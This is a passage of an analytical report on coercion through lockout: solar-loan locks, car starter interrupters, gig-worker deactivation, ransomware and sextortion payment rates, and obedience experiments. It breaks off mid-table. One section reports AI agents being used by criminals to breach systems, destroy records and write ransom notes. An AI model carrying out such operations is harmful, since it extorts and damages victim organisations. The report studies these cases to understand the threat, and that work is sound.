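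The researchers found no significant change in what families owned, sold or owed, or in how often they ran short of money for food or medicine. But the study could have missed a moderate loss. Its estimate for a family's assets minus its debts was a loss of $76, with a margin of error from a loss of about $360 to a gain of about $200. The average family in the control group had $1,219 in assets after debts.

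The lock left the median secured household without power from its system for 50 of the first 200 days, and a quarter of households without it for more than 150. Some of these families presumably chose to skip days when light was worth less to them than the payment, which the contract allowed. Others had no money. The experiment cannot separate the two groups, but the difference matters for judging whether the lock is fair.

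### What the experiment can and cannot show

No other evidence isolates the effect of lockout so well. The experiment assigned the lock at random and gave everyone the same price, deposit and text-message reminders, so the lock's effect did not come merely from reminding people to pay. Studies of ordinary collateral usually lack such a comparison group. In a Kenyan experiment with loans for water tanks, for example, the lender could repossess the tank from borrowers in every group. Fenix could also collect its equipment by hand, but it did so in fewer than 5% of defaults because trips to remote villages cost too much. Repayment therefore rose with hardly any physical force.

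However, this result comes only from customers who had already paid off a solar system under the same kind of lock and had asked for the loan. They knew what the lock did, and those who said they would pay most for an extra day of light were the least willing to accept it. Everyone in the experiment also stood to lose access to future loans by defaulting, so the lock added to an existing threat. Gertler and colleagues calculate that the lock's pressure could be up to two-thirds stronger on borrowers who have no future loans to lose.

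Nobody demanded money that the borrower did not owe, either. The experiment shows that a lock gets more people to keep an agreement they made. It did not test whether a lock would get people to do something they had never agreed to, such as signing away a legal claim, and it compared a lock with no lock, not with a repossession agent. Losing solar light is also a modest penalty, since it makes a family's evening worse but doesn't stop them from getting to work.

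### Cars that will not start

US car lenders have more leverage. They use starter interrupters, the devices that stop the borrower's car in the earlier examples, which can also sound a warning inside the car. Gertler and colleagues cite a 2014 press report that more than two million vehicles had one. A vendor of the devices estimates that they are in 35% to 70% of cars bought with subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit). But a vendor gains from making them look standard, and a range that wide is closer to a guess than a count.

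The best-documented case of abuse concerns USASF Servicing, a Georgia company that collected loans for an affiliated chain of 31 car dealerships. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, sued USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times when the borrower was not in default or was already talking to the company about upcoming payments. The bureau also alleged that USASF had disabled cars at least 1,500 times after explicitly promising not to.

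Under the definition used here, sending a warning tone to a borrower who is up to date is coercion, because it threatens her with losing a car she is entitled to drive. The broken promises damaged assurance, because a borrower who arranges to pay on Friday and finds her car disabled on Wednesday learns that cooperating does not protect her. She may pay anyway because she needs the car. The CFPB did not say how many times USASF used the devices correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its figures.

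USASF never answered the complaint, so the allegations went uncontested in court. It filed for bankruptcy within the month, and the CFPB asked for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not appear. According to the CFPB's page on the case, *USASF Servicing, LLC*, the court found the company liable in August 2024 and three months later ordered it to pay $32.6 million to consumers and a $10 million penalty.

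In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024), the judge accepted an expert's estimate of $500 of harm for each wrongful disabling and $100 for each day of mistaken warning tones. By those figures, the tones caused about $21.3 million of harm and the disablings about $3.8 million. Most of the harm came from threats that the company had no right to make and mostly did not carry out.

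The borrowers may not have received any of the money. USASF had stopped operating, and a trustee was liquidating its remaining assets. The judge ranked the penalty behind the company's unsecured creditors, so the borrowers had a claim only on whatever was left after those creditors were paid.

No federal rule forbids the devices. In 2022 consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to ban remote disabling as a way to repossess cars. *The FTC CARS Rule Part 2* (Witte, 2024), written for the Consumer Federation of America, reports that the FTC declined and that its new rule on car sales only forbade dealers to mislead buyers about when they might lose the car. A federal appeals court threw out that rule in January 2025 on procedural grounds. The general ban on unfair practices, which the CFPB used against USASF, remains law, but it protects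 borrowers only if someone enforces it. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) counts 47 cases that the CFPB has dropped or ended under its current leadership and one that it has started. The group campaigns against that leadership, but its count of court cases is easy to check.

### Is a lock kinder than a tow truck?

Lenders argue that lockout is milder than repossession, because the borrower keeps the car and can use it again as soon as she pays. They also argue that it lets them lend to people they would otherwise refuse.

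Gertler and colleagues broadly agree in the case of the solar loans. They call the lock temporary and reversible, point out that most people accept physical repossession, and note that the unsecured loans lost far too much money for any firm to offer them. About 15% of the households in their sample had been refused a loan in the previous year. For someone who could not otherwise get a loan, an honest lockout contract looks like an offer.

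A single lockout is milder than a repossession, but lockouts happen more often. Sending an agent to find a car costs money, so a lender thinks before doing it, while a lock costs almost nothing. In Uganda, Fenix hardly ever repossessed a system, but the median borrower spent a quarter of the period locked out. Fifty days of lockout might not be milder than a small chance of repossession. American lenders can also do both. USASF disabled cars and, the court found, wrongly repossessed some. Whether the harm from locking a car is reversible also depends on the borrower's job, because a worker who misses three shifts may not get them back.

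The argument about access to credit has better support, but Gertler and colleagues' own model limits it. A stronger lock lets a lender serve riskier households, which benefit. It also lets a lender without competitors charge more to households that would have gotten a loan anyway. When borrowers are not very poor, the losses can outweigh the gains.

Lenders can also get some of the benefit of lockout without switching anything off. In a separate randomised trial, reported in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram), a digital lender asked some applicants for a cash deposit that it later refunded in full. These applicants were less likely to take the loan, but those who did repaid much better, even though the deposit gave them no extra reason to repay. A deposit can therefore replace lockout's selection effect, but not the pressure to repay, which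 accounted for about two-thirds of lockout's effect in Uganda. A deposit also excludes people who have no cash to put down. Lenders without either tool have sometimes shamed debtors in public, which the next section covers along with blackmail.

### When the account is the job

A courier who works through an app depends on her account as much as the borrower depends on her car. The app offers her orders and gives her a short time to accept each one. It records where she goes, how long she takes and how customers rate her, and uses those records to decide which orders and bonuses she sees next. If her ratings or other measures fall too far, or if the software flags possible fraud, the company can suspend or close her account, which platform workers call deactivation. Software can do all of this, including suspending or closing the account, without anyone at the company being involved.

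The Ugandan borrower knew exactly what would unlock her solar battery, but a courier may not know which refusals or bad ratings could get her account deactivated, or whether anything she does would restore it. Even a threat this vague can control her. Suppose she expects a suspension to cost her €3,000 in lost income, and she thinks that turning down one order adds one percentage point to the chance of it. Refusing then has an expected cost of €30, which is more than she earns from most deliveries. She will accept a delivery on icy roads even though nobody has threatened to suspend her for refusing it.

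*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) draws on research in the United States and a dozen other countries, where some workers described accepting unsafe orders because of bonuses, ratings and other pressure from the software. It reports that workers also spent 30% to 50% of their hours waiting for orders without pay. A report last month by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that over 40% of platform workers described invasive surveillance, little autonomy and "gamification", which means turning work into a contest for points and targets. That figure comes from Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian summary of a news report, so the exact wording of the survey question is uncertain.

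Other recent surveys measure how hard the work is. French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde surveyed more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux and found that they worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden found that German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. These results are what we would expect if riders could not easily refuse work, but poverty and inexperience would also produce them.

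Human Rights Watch also refers to arbitrary deactivations. But none of these surveys counts how many accounts platforms suspend, how many workers appeal, or how many get their accounts back. A high rate of successful appeals would show that the software often punishes people who did nothing wrong, as the CFPB alleged of USASF. Without these numbers, the evidence supports a claim about fear and pressure better than a claim about how often deactivations are mistaken.

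Warehouses apply the same techniques to people with ordinary employment contracts. A handheld scanner can time each item a picker collects, software can compare the total with a target, and a few slow hours can produce a warning or a draft dismissal for a manager to sign. Employers have always been able to dismiss people, and the scanner mainly helps them observe work more closely. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, an employer who can see and dictate effort no longer has to adjust the pressure to what the worker could earn elsewhere. Warehouses are far from that extreme because scanners measure speed but not care or judgement, though each improvement in measurement moves them closer to it.

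### Is it forced labour?

The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which the person has not volunteered. The ILO reads "penalty" broadly, so it can include the loss of rights or privileges as well as physical violence. Deactivation could therefore meet the penalty half of the definition.

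The requirement that the person has not volunteered is much harder to meet. A courier chooses to sign up and can delete the app at any time. Badly needing the money does not by itself make her work forced, or most jobs would qualify. The case that her work is forced is stronger when the platform controls something besides her future orders. If it withheld €800 she had already earned until she worked another weekend, she would be working to recover her own money. A scooter debt that she could repay only with wages from the platform would raise a similar problem.

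In this report, coercion covers more than forced labour. Platforms generally classify couriers as freelancers, who are entitled to turn down jobs. Threatening to penalise a courier for turning one down is therefore coercive, because the penalty would leave her worse off than she is entitled to expect. If the platform claims it may discipline her because it directs her work, it is treating her as an employee. In most European countries, employees have a right to notice and a fair procedure before dismissal, and closing her account overnight violates that right.

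### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has tried to settle both questions in one law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that, under the directive, the law presumes employment when the facts show direction and control, whatever the contract says, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Monitoring by software can count among those facts. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. The European Commission estimates that about one in five of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers has the wrong employment status.

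The rules on software apply more directly to lockout. According to the National Law Review, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The people who oversee the systems must have the competence and authority to override them. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and share the results with their representatives. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also ask for human review of important decisions and contest them. Platforms may not track workers off duty, read their private conversations, predict who will join a union, or process data on their emotional or psychological state.

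Human review of suspensions should help couriers whom the software has mistaken for cheats, but the platform can still use the threat of suspension to control couriers. In the previous section's example, a reviewer who corrected errors made a threat slightly stronger, because targets could trust that obeying would keep them safe. Likewise, if a platform suspends only the right people, couriers will watch their ratings as closely as before, and with better reason. The effect of review will also depend heavily on how many cases each reviewer handles. Someone who approves 400 suspensions a day has the authority to override the software but not the time. The directive also covers only platform work, so a warehouse picker with an ordinary contract gains nothing from it.

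Most couriers do not yet have these rights in practice. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that delay was not especially dramatic in countries with elections around that time, but she saw a serious risk that Czechia would use the new law to weaken protection for other workers.

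Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether it will agree. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, but that is slow. The court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for missing a 2021 deadline to adopt a directive on whistle-blowers. Until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company.

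## How far has blackmail been automated, and how often does it work?

Criminals also use lockout against people who owe them nothing. Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a digital key, which the attacker offers to sell. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, and some now steal files without encrypting them. A company can test a key it buys, but if it pays to have stolen files deleted, it has only the attacker's claim that they are gone.

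### How many companies pay

Coveware, a firm that advises victims during extortion cases, has the longest run of figures. The share of its cases that ended in payment fell from a yearly average of 77% to 24% over the seven years to 2025, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports a share of 19% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. The share rose slightly in the third quarter, to just over 20%, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

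These are Coveware's own cases, and Veeam, which owns Coveware, warns that they are not a representative sample. A small firm that panics and pays on the first night may never hire an adviser like Coveware. Veeam also sells backup software, so it gains when companies believe they can restore their files and refuse to pay.

Other counts use different groups of victims.

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
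|---|---|---|
| Veeam, second quarter of 2026 | All Coveware cases | 19% |
| Veeam, second quarter of 2026 | Coveware cases with stolen data and no encryption | 15% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Ransomware victims, with payments traced on blockchains | 28% |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% |

The third row comes from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), which covers the yearly analysis by the blockchain research company Chainalysis. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures as 79% in 2022 and 64% in 2024, so most of the fall would have happened in a single year. The rate among Coveware's cases fell only from 30% to 24% between 2024 and 2025. The two series show fairly similar current rates but different declines, probably because they count victims differently.

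The security company Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) seems to contradict both, as it found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average of the past four years. But attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks it surveyed, so about 27% of all the attacks led to payment by a victim with encrypted data. That is near the Chainalysis figure, although it leaves out anyone who paid over stolen data alone.

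About half of victims (48%) still pay when attackers have stopped their organisation from working, much as they did four years ago. Far fewer (15%) pay when the threat rests only on stolen data. Part of this gap must come from comparing a survey with one firm's clients, but the compliance formula predicts a gap in this direction, because victims can check whether attackers restore their systems but not whether they delete the stolen data.

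Attackers collected about $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it traces more payments. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks than in 2024, so the average amount collected per claimed attack fell by between a third and two-fifths. But the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as gangs pursued larger victims.

Large companies pay far more than that. In Sophos's survey of enterprises, the median demand nearly doubled to $2 million and the median payment reached $1.54 million (Help Net Security, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*, 2026). Of the companies that disclosed both the demand and the payment, just over half negotiated a lower price, but one in five paid more than the attackers first demanded.

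### Why more victims refuse

Backups are the usual explanation for why some victims don't pay. About two-thirds of the enterprises with encrypted data used backups to restore at least some of it. But just over half paid a ransom and recovered data, and some did both, so having a backup does not always keep a victim from paying. Backups also don't protect against blackmail over a stolen copy of the data.

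For stolen data, distrust probably matters more. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the systems of LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, and found data that the group had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) acknowledges that many professionals had recommended paying because LockBit seemed to have a financial reason to keep its word, which was sensible reasoning but turned out to be wrong.

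Later cases have made the promise look worse. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete what it had stolen, and that the group later listed MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. Leaked internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which extorts law firms, named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

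Each of these stories raises q, the chance that the harm comes even after paying. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, tells company boards to ask whether payment would "meaningfully change the probability, timing, or severity of future harm". His question is about the gap between p and q, with timing added. Timing is the best remaining argument for paying. Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk of a leak in the short or medium term, and a six-month delay could be worth a good deal to a company in the middle of a merger.

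Official scrutiny also now heavily discourages payments, according to Chainalysis, and Coveware notes that a company that pays usually still has to notify regulators and the people affected. A legal ban would go further. It could protect a city government the way a time lock protects a bank clerk, as long as the attacker knew about the ban and cared. Public bodies are still far from that position. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local governments paid, the highest share of any sector.

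Victims who refuse to pay can also be harmed. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail rejected a demand for 10 million francs in 2026, and the attackers leaked 201 gigabytes of its files. Berlin's state government refused to pay 30 bitcoin, and a group called Rhysida published about 5.8 terabytes, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Schelling's blackmailer had nothing to gain by publishing after a refusal, but a gang with a name and a public leak site does, because publishing shows future victims that it carries out its threats.

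### Threats over intimate images

Sextortion is extortion by threatening to release intimate images, real or fabricated. The perpetrator may want money, more images, sexual contact or a partner's return. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries by RMIT University researchers working with Google, 14.5% said they had been victims and 4.8% admitted doing it to someone else (RMIT University, *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*). Almost 16% of Australian respondents had been victims, men more often than women, according to The New Daily's *'You're not alone'* (2024).

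A sample of that size leaves little room for chance error, but the results could still be biased. People who have experienced sextortion may be more willing than others to answer questions about it, or much less willing. Many people who have threatened an ex-partner presumably won't admit it, so 4.8% is probably too low. The figures also cover a whole lifetime and every kind of offender, so they are a poor guide to how many people strangers threaten online each year.

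*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a study led by the Australian Institute of Criminology, reports that 11.3% of 1,953 adolescents aged 16 to 18 had experienced sexual extortion. More than half of those victims were under 16 the first time, and one in three had been sexually extorted more than once.

*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that boys and girls tended to face different demands. Among the victims, 79% of boys and 34% of girls received demands for money, while 60% of girls and 18% of boys received demands for more intimate material. About two-thirds of all victims had only ever met the offender online. The other third knew the person offline, so distant criminals using software do not account for the whole problem.

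The demand for more images is especially harmful because a girl who sends a second picture to stop someone from publishing the first gives that person more to threaten her with. Paying money doesn't hand over a new picture, but it buys only a promise about the old one. The law firms that paid the Silent Ransom Group got the same kind of promise, even though they had far better advice.

The surveys measure how many people receive these threats, which is little help in estimating how many give in. Ransomware payment rates are available because companies hire advisers who follow each case until the company pays or refuses. A fifteen-year-old who deals with a threat alone leaves no such record. Telling a parent or another trusted adult is the hardest step for many victims, but it weakens the offender's leverage, which relies on the victim's fear of being found out.

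### What official counts miss

Police learn about blackmail when a victim reports it, but victims who pay or obey do so to keep the matter private, so they are less likely to come forward than those who refuse. Young victims may also fear punishment for having sent the picture, and adults may doubt that the police can act against an anonymous account abroad. Police figures will therefore understate the number of cases, and they will understate the success rate even more.

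Crime tables can also undercount repeat offences. If one report covers five demands over three months, a table may show one case, whereas a survey can ask about each demand. Surveys miss some victims too, because some people will not tell a researcher either, but respondents risk much less by answering a survey than by going to the police.

Ransomware gangs publish their own lists of victims. The research firm Comparitech found 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which the organisations involved had confirmed only 247. Another firm, Check Point, counted 2,830 victims on leak sites in the same quarter. These lists can overcount, because gangs like to look busy, and one group posted a batch that apparently consisted of old cases. They also undercount, since a company that pays quickly to avoid being listed may never appear.

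### Debt collectors in the contact list

Some lending apps put similar pressure on people with small debts. The app asks for access to the phone's contacts before paying out a loan. If a repayment is late, the lender or its collectors threaten to message the borrower's relatives, friends or employer.

A lender is entitled to ask a borrower for the money owed or to sue for it. But borrowers can reasonably expect that a late payment will not damage their standing at work, so threatening that standing is coercion even when the debt is real. Having tapped "allow" on a permission request does not change this much, because few people who tap it expect a collector to write to their relatives.

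The lender copies the borrower's contact list before any payment is missed, so it has no need to search for secrets. It can make its threat credible by messaging one relative first. Its promise to stop once paid is less credible, because repaying the loan does not erase the copied list. A lender also has a business to protect, so regulators can put pressure on it in ways they can't with an anonymous extortionist.

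The Ugandan repayment results are not reliable evidence of how well shaming works, because shaming differs from the solar lock in two ways. Fenix could switch a borrower's light back on, but a lender can't make an employer forget a message. The lock can also work again every month, while shaming loses most of its force once everybody knows about the debt. A lender that messages the borrower's whole contact list after the first late payment has used up its threat and may get nothing, so a shrewd lender will spend longer threatening to send messages than sending them.

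Ransomware gangs now also put pressure on people around the target, as lending apps do, even though those people owe nothing and have agreed to nothing. Veeam describes attackers who first contact a company's clients with a sample of stolen data so that the clients will press the company to pay. Phone makers could fairly easily stop lending apps from using this tactic by refusing them access to contacts.

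### What AI does, and what people still do

An extortionist has to find a target, learn who matters to them, obtain or invent something damaging, write the demand and handle the replies. AI tools can now help with most of this work, though the documented cases vary in how much of it the extortionist delegated to them.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to run an extortion operation. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* says the operation hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* explains that the agent automated the search for weak points and the theft of passwords, and that the attacker stole sensitive data instead of encrypting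 it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might have taken a team. A person still launched the scheme and stood to collect the money. The figure of 17 counts the organisations attacked and doesn't show how many paid.

Security researchers at Unit 42 documented a much clumsier offender in February 2026. He asked a language model for an extortion plan and got a script with deadlines and pressure tactics. He then delivered the threat himself in a video recorded from his bed, visibly drunk or drugged and reading the script word for word from a screen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*. Unit 42 called this "vibe extortion" and concluded that AI had made the man look professional without making him any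 smarter.

The most automated case is from July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The AI agent broke into a company's systems, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, destroyed the originals and wrote the ransom note. According to ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim.

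The attack failed as coercion because the agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it. Paying could not have restored the records, so a victim who knew this would have had no reason to pay. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation but also a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the operator had supplied it. The account comes only from Sysdig. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out that nobody independent has confirmed it and that Sysdig sells products to detect such attacks.

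The agent could break in and destroy without the victim's cooperation, but extortion also requires the victim to believe in a deal, and the agent neglected that part. It left an email address for the victim to write to, so the case doesn't show whether an AI can bargain. A more careful operator could presumably fix the missing key, and the next agent may not make the same mistake.

Outside these cases, Unit 42 reports that criminals use AI to gather public information about people and tailor messages to their jobs and relationships. *Reducing ransomware risk*, from Unit 42's parent company Palo Alto Networks, adds that attackers can probe hundreds of targets at once and then concentrate on those that look weak. Both sources mostly describe how attackers get into a network, which happens before they decide what to threaten.

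### Cheaper, or more effective?

The evidence that AI makes blackmail cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes blackmail more effective. One person can attack 17 organisations in a month, someone who cannot write a convincing threat can obtain one, and operators can pursue several targets at once. The average price of access to a hacked organisation fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ. Chainalysis lists AI among the causes, along with the large number of stolen passwords on sale. At that price, attackers can recover the cost of access even if fewer than one victim in a hundred makes a median-sized payment.

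The closest measure of how well blackmail works is the share of victims who pay, which has fallen during the years in which criminals adopted AI. This does not prove that AI-written threats are less effective, because backups improved and distrust grew over the same period. AI might have made victims more likely to pay while other factors reduced payment by more. None of the cases above compares AI-written demands with human-written ones, so the claim that AI makes blackmail more effective remains untested.

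Mass campaigns give some indirect evidence. The gang CL0P looks for a flaw in software that many companies use, steals data from all of them at once and then extorts each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid in CL0P's first such campaign, in early 2021, and the gang probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Coveware judged that the method was becoming less effective by the fifth campaign, in late 2025, because companies had seen it before.

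The largest payments of the second quarter of 2026 went to the Silent Ransom Group, which instead chose a few victims with a great deal to lose and put labour into each. Its members telephoned employees of law firms while posing as technical support, and some walked into offices pretending to be IT staff. Coveware credits the group with much of the 176% jump in the average payment, to $1.9 million, while the median payment halved. That pattern reversed in the next quarter, so a few cases can swing these averages.

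AI could make blackmail more effective by reducing the labour needed to give victims that kind of attention. Lawyers' profile pages list their telephone numbers and specialisms, and a program can read thousands of these pages. Coveware forecast that the campaign would reach most of the 100 largest American law firms, in a letter that it openly described as an appeal to fear. If operators can automate the research and the telephone calls, the trade-off between reaching many people and frightening each of them would weaken. The Silent Ransom Group's success so far is an example of what that labour can achieve, and there is no sign that the group automated it.

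More groups with cheap access could have produced the record number of attacks in 2026 without any help from AI. Check Point counted 117 active groups in the third quarter, 42 of them claiming victims for the first time, after police had broken up several of the larger gangs. Some writers credit AI with the record, and Infosecurity Magazine offers it as a possible explanation. AI may be one reason it has become so easy to start a gang.

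### When any picture could be a fake

Blackmailers can now use fabricated images to threaten people who have never sent a compromising picture, because an ordinary photograph from a social media page can be enough to make one. In the Australian survey, two in five of the adolescents who had experienced extortion said that the offender had used digitally manipulated material. That figure covers older editing methods as well as AI, but Henry, Ray and Stevens, who worked on the RMIT research, argue that easy-to-use AI tools are making the problem worse.

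The same tools might eventually weaken blackmail. If anyone can fabricate an intimate picture, victims can claim that a real one is fake. Viewers would believe such pictures less, so the threatened harm would shrink and victims would have less reason to pay. Someone threatened with a fake picture may also find it easier to go to the police or a parent, because they have nothing to confess.

This could help an adult with a sceptical employer and a supportive partner quite soon. It helps much less when the harm does not depend on people believing the picture is real. A teenager whose classmates pass round a fabricated nude is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Real pictures also tend to come with other evidence that is harder to explain away, such as the messages in which the victim sent them. A victim who denies a real picture also has to keep up the lie, perhaps to a spouse.

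The victim also has to believe beforehand that the denial will seem plausible. Someone with an hour to pay is unlikely to work out how sceptical their friends will be. Companies, by contrast, may not know whether an attacker really has their files. Umerley advises them to check samples and test claims before reacting to a deadline, particularly with lone operators, who may exaggerate what they have. This advice does little for a person threatened with a fake, who already knows it is fake and fears the reaction of people who cannot tell.

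## Will people obey an authority they meet only on a screen?

Some criminals pose as police officers or judges on video calls and frighten people with state powers they don't have. Unlike blackmailers, they don't need a photograph or a stolen file, or even a believable claim to have one. Their method depends on how readily people obey an authority who is not in the room. Researchers have studied this kind of obedience mostly with machines in charge, such as a chatbot that sets a rule or a robot that tells someone to keep working.

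### A rule with no penalty

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment with 977 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 20 coins on the screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to press the button only after a sign changed from minus to plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Following the rule therefore cut the most they could keep from $2 to 80 cents. Breaking it brought no penalty and harmed nobody.

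The researchers told about half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and told the others that a fellow Prolific user had. Both statements were true, because the team had already asked Prolific users and ChatGPT whether they would impose the rule, and 28% of the users and 45 out of 100 ChatGPT sessions had said yes.

When ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of participants followed it, compared with 63.9% when a person had. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more participants would obey the person. They also checked whether the study could have missed a meaningful difference, and concluded that any gap was smaller than 6.7 percentage points.

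Participants faced no penalty for refusing, so by the compliance formula nobody should have obeyed. Many did, and answers to later questions suggest why. About a third of participants said they would follow the rule no matter how many others disapproved of breaking it, and roughly another third said they would follow it if enough others disapproved. An operator who threatens people can therefore build on a habit of obedience that many already have.

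It is less clear whom the participants were obeying. Both groups got the rule from the researchers' instructions, so the name attached to it may have mattered little. In related experiments, people obeyed at similar rates whether the rule came from the experimenter, an anonymous stranger or a political opponent.

The stakes were also small. Following the rule cost $1.20, and the researchers paid out on only one of four tasks, picked at random. If each task was equally likely to be picked, obeying cost 30 cents on average. Suri and colleagues note that people might react differently to a rule that raises a moral question or benefits whoever set it.

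### Robots that tell people to carry on

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested obedience with a more unpleasant task, renaming computer files. Whenever participants wanted to stop, the experimenter pressed them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant objected five times. The experimenter was a person in a lab coat for some participants and a small, childlike robot on a desk for others. Although the researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit at any time, 86% of those with the human experimenter and 46% of those with the robot continued for the full 80 minutes.

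IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* concluded that people would probably obey a robot nearly as predictably as a human. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results, in which 46% obeyed the robot and 86% obeyed the human. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), an earlier report on the experiment, says more cautiously that people obeyed this particular robot less than they obeyed a person. The robot was also less independent than it looked, because someone in the next room controlled it. Some participants assumed it was malfunctioning when it made a strange request, and some seemed to treat a person as the real authority behind it.

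Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues followed this up with several kinds of robot in *Please continue, we need more data* (2016). Again, about half of the participants carried on after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect from the robot's body or from whether people thought it was acting on its own. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

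*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing obedience to a human authority on a screen. Sixty civilians practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images under a coach. The coach was a person or one of two robots, and was either beside them or on live video. Each time participants asked to move on to the test, up to four times, the coach urged them to keep practising.

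After first asking to stop, participants practised for about 22 more minutes with the human coach and about 10 with either robot. On average, they continued for nearly 16 minutes when the coach was in the room and nearly 12 when the coach was on video. With only ten people in each combination of coach and setting, the difference between room and video was borderline statistically significant. If the difference is real, people continue for about a quarter less time when the authority is on video. Haring and colleagues repeated the study with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, without the video comparison. The cadets again complied less with robots than with a person.

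### Robots in Milgram's experiment

In the most famous obedience experiment, run at Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person electric shocks for each wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but 65% of volunteers went up to the maximum 450 volts. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that obedience across his many variations averaged about 43% and ranged from 0% to 92.5%, depending on factors such as how close the victim was and whether the experimenter was present. People might therefore be much less likely to obey an authority on a screen.

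*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared a professor with a robot in a milder version of Milgram's experiment, with 20 people in each group. The top level was 150 volts, the most that researchers may now use in such studies, according to Science in Poland. In both groups, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten buttons, according to Reporterzy.info's *Milgram Experiment 2023. AI Can Encourage Violence*. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, and at 90% there was little room for either authority to get more obedience.

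Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) gave people a tedious task and found that 63% obeyed when a robot gave the orders and 75% when a person did. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

| Study | What participants had to do | Obeyed a machine | Obeyed a person |
|---|---|---|---|
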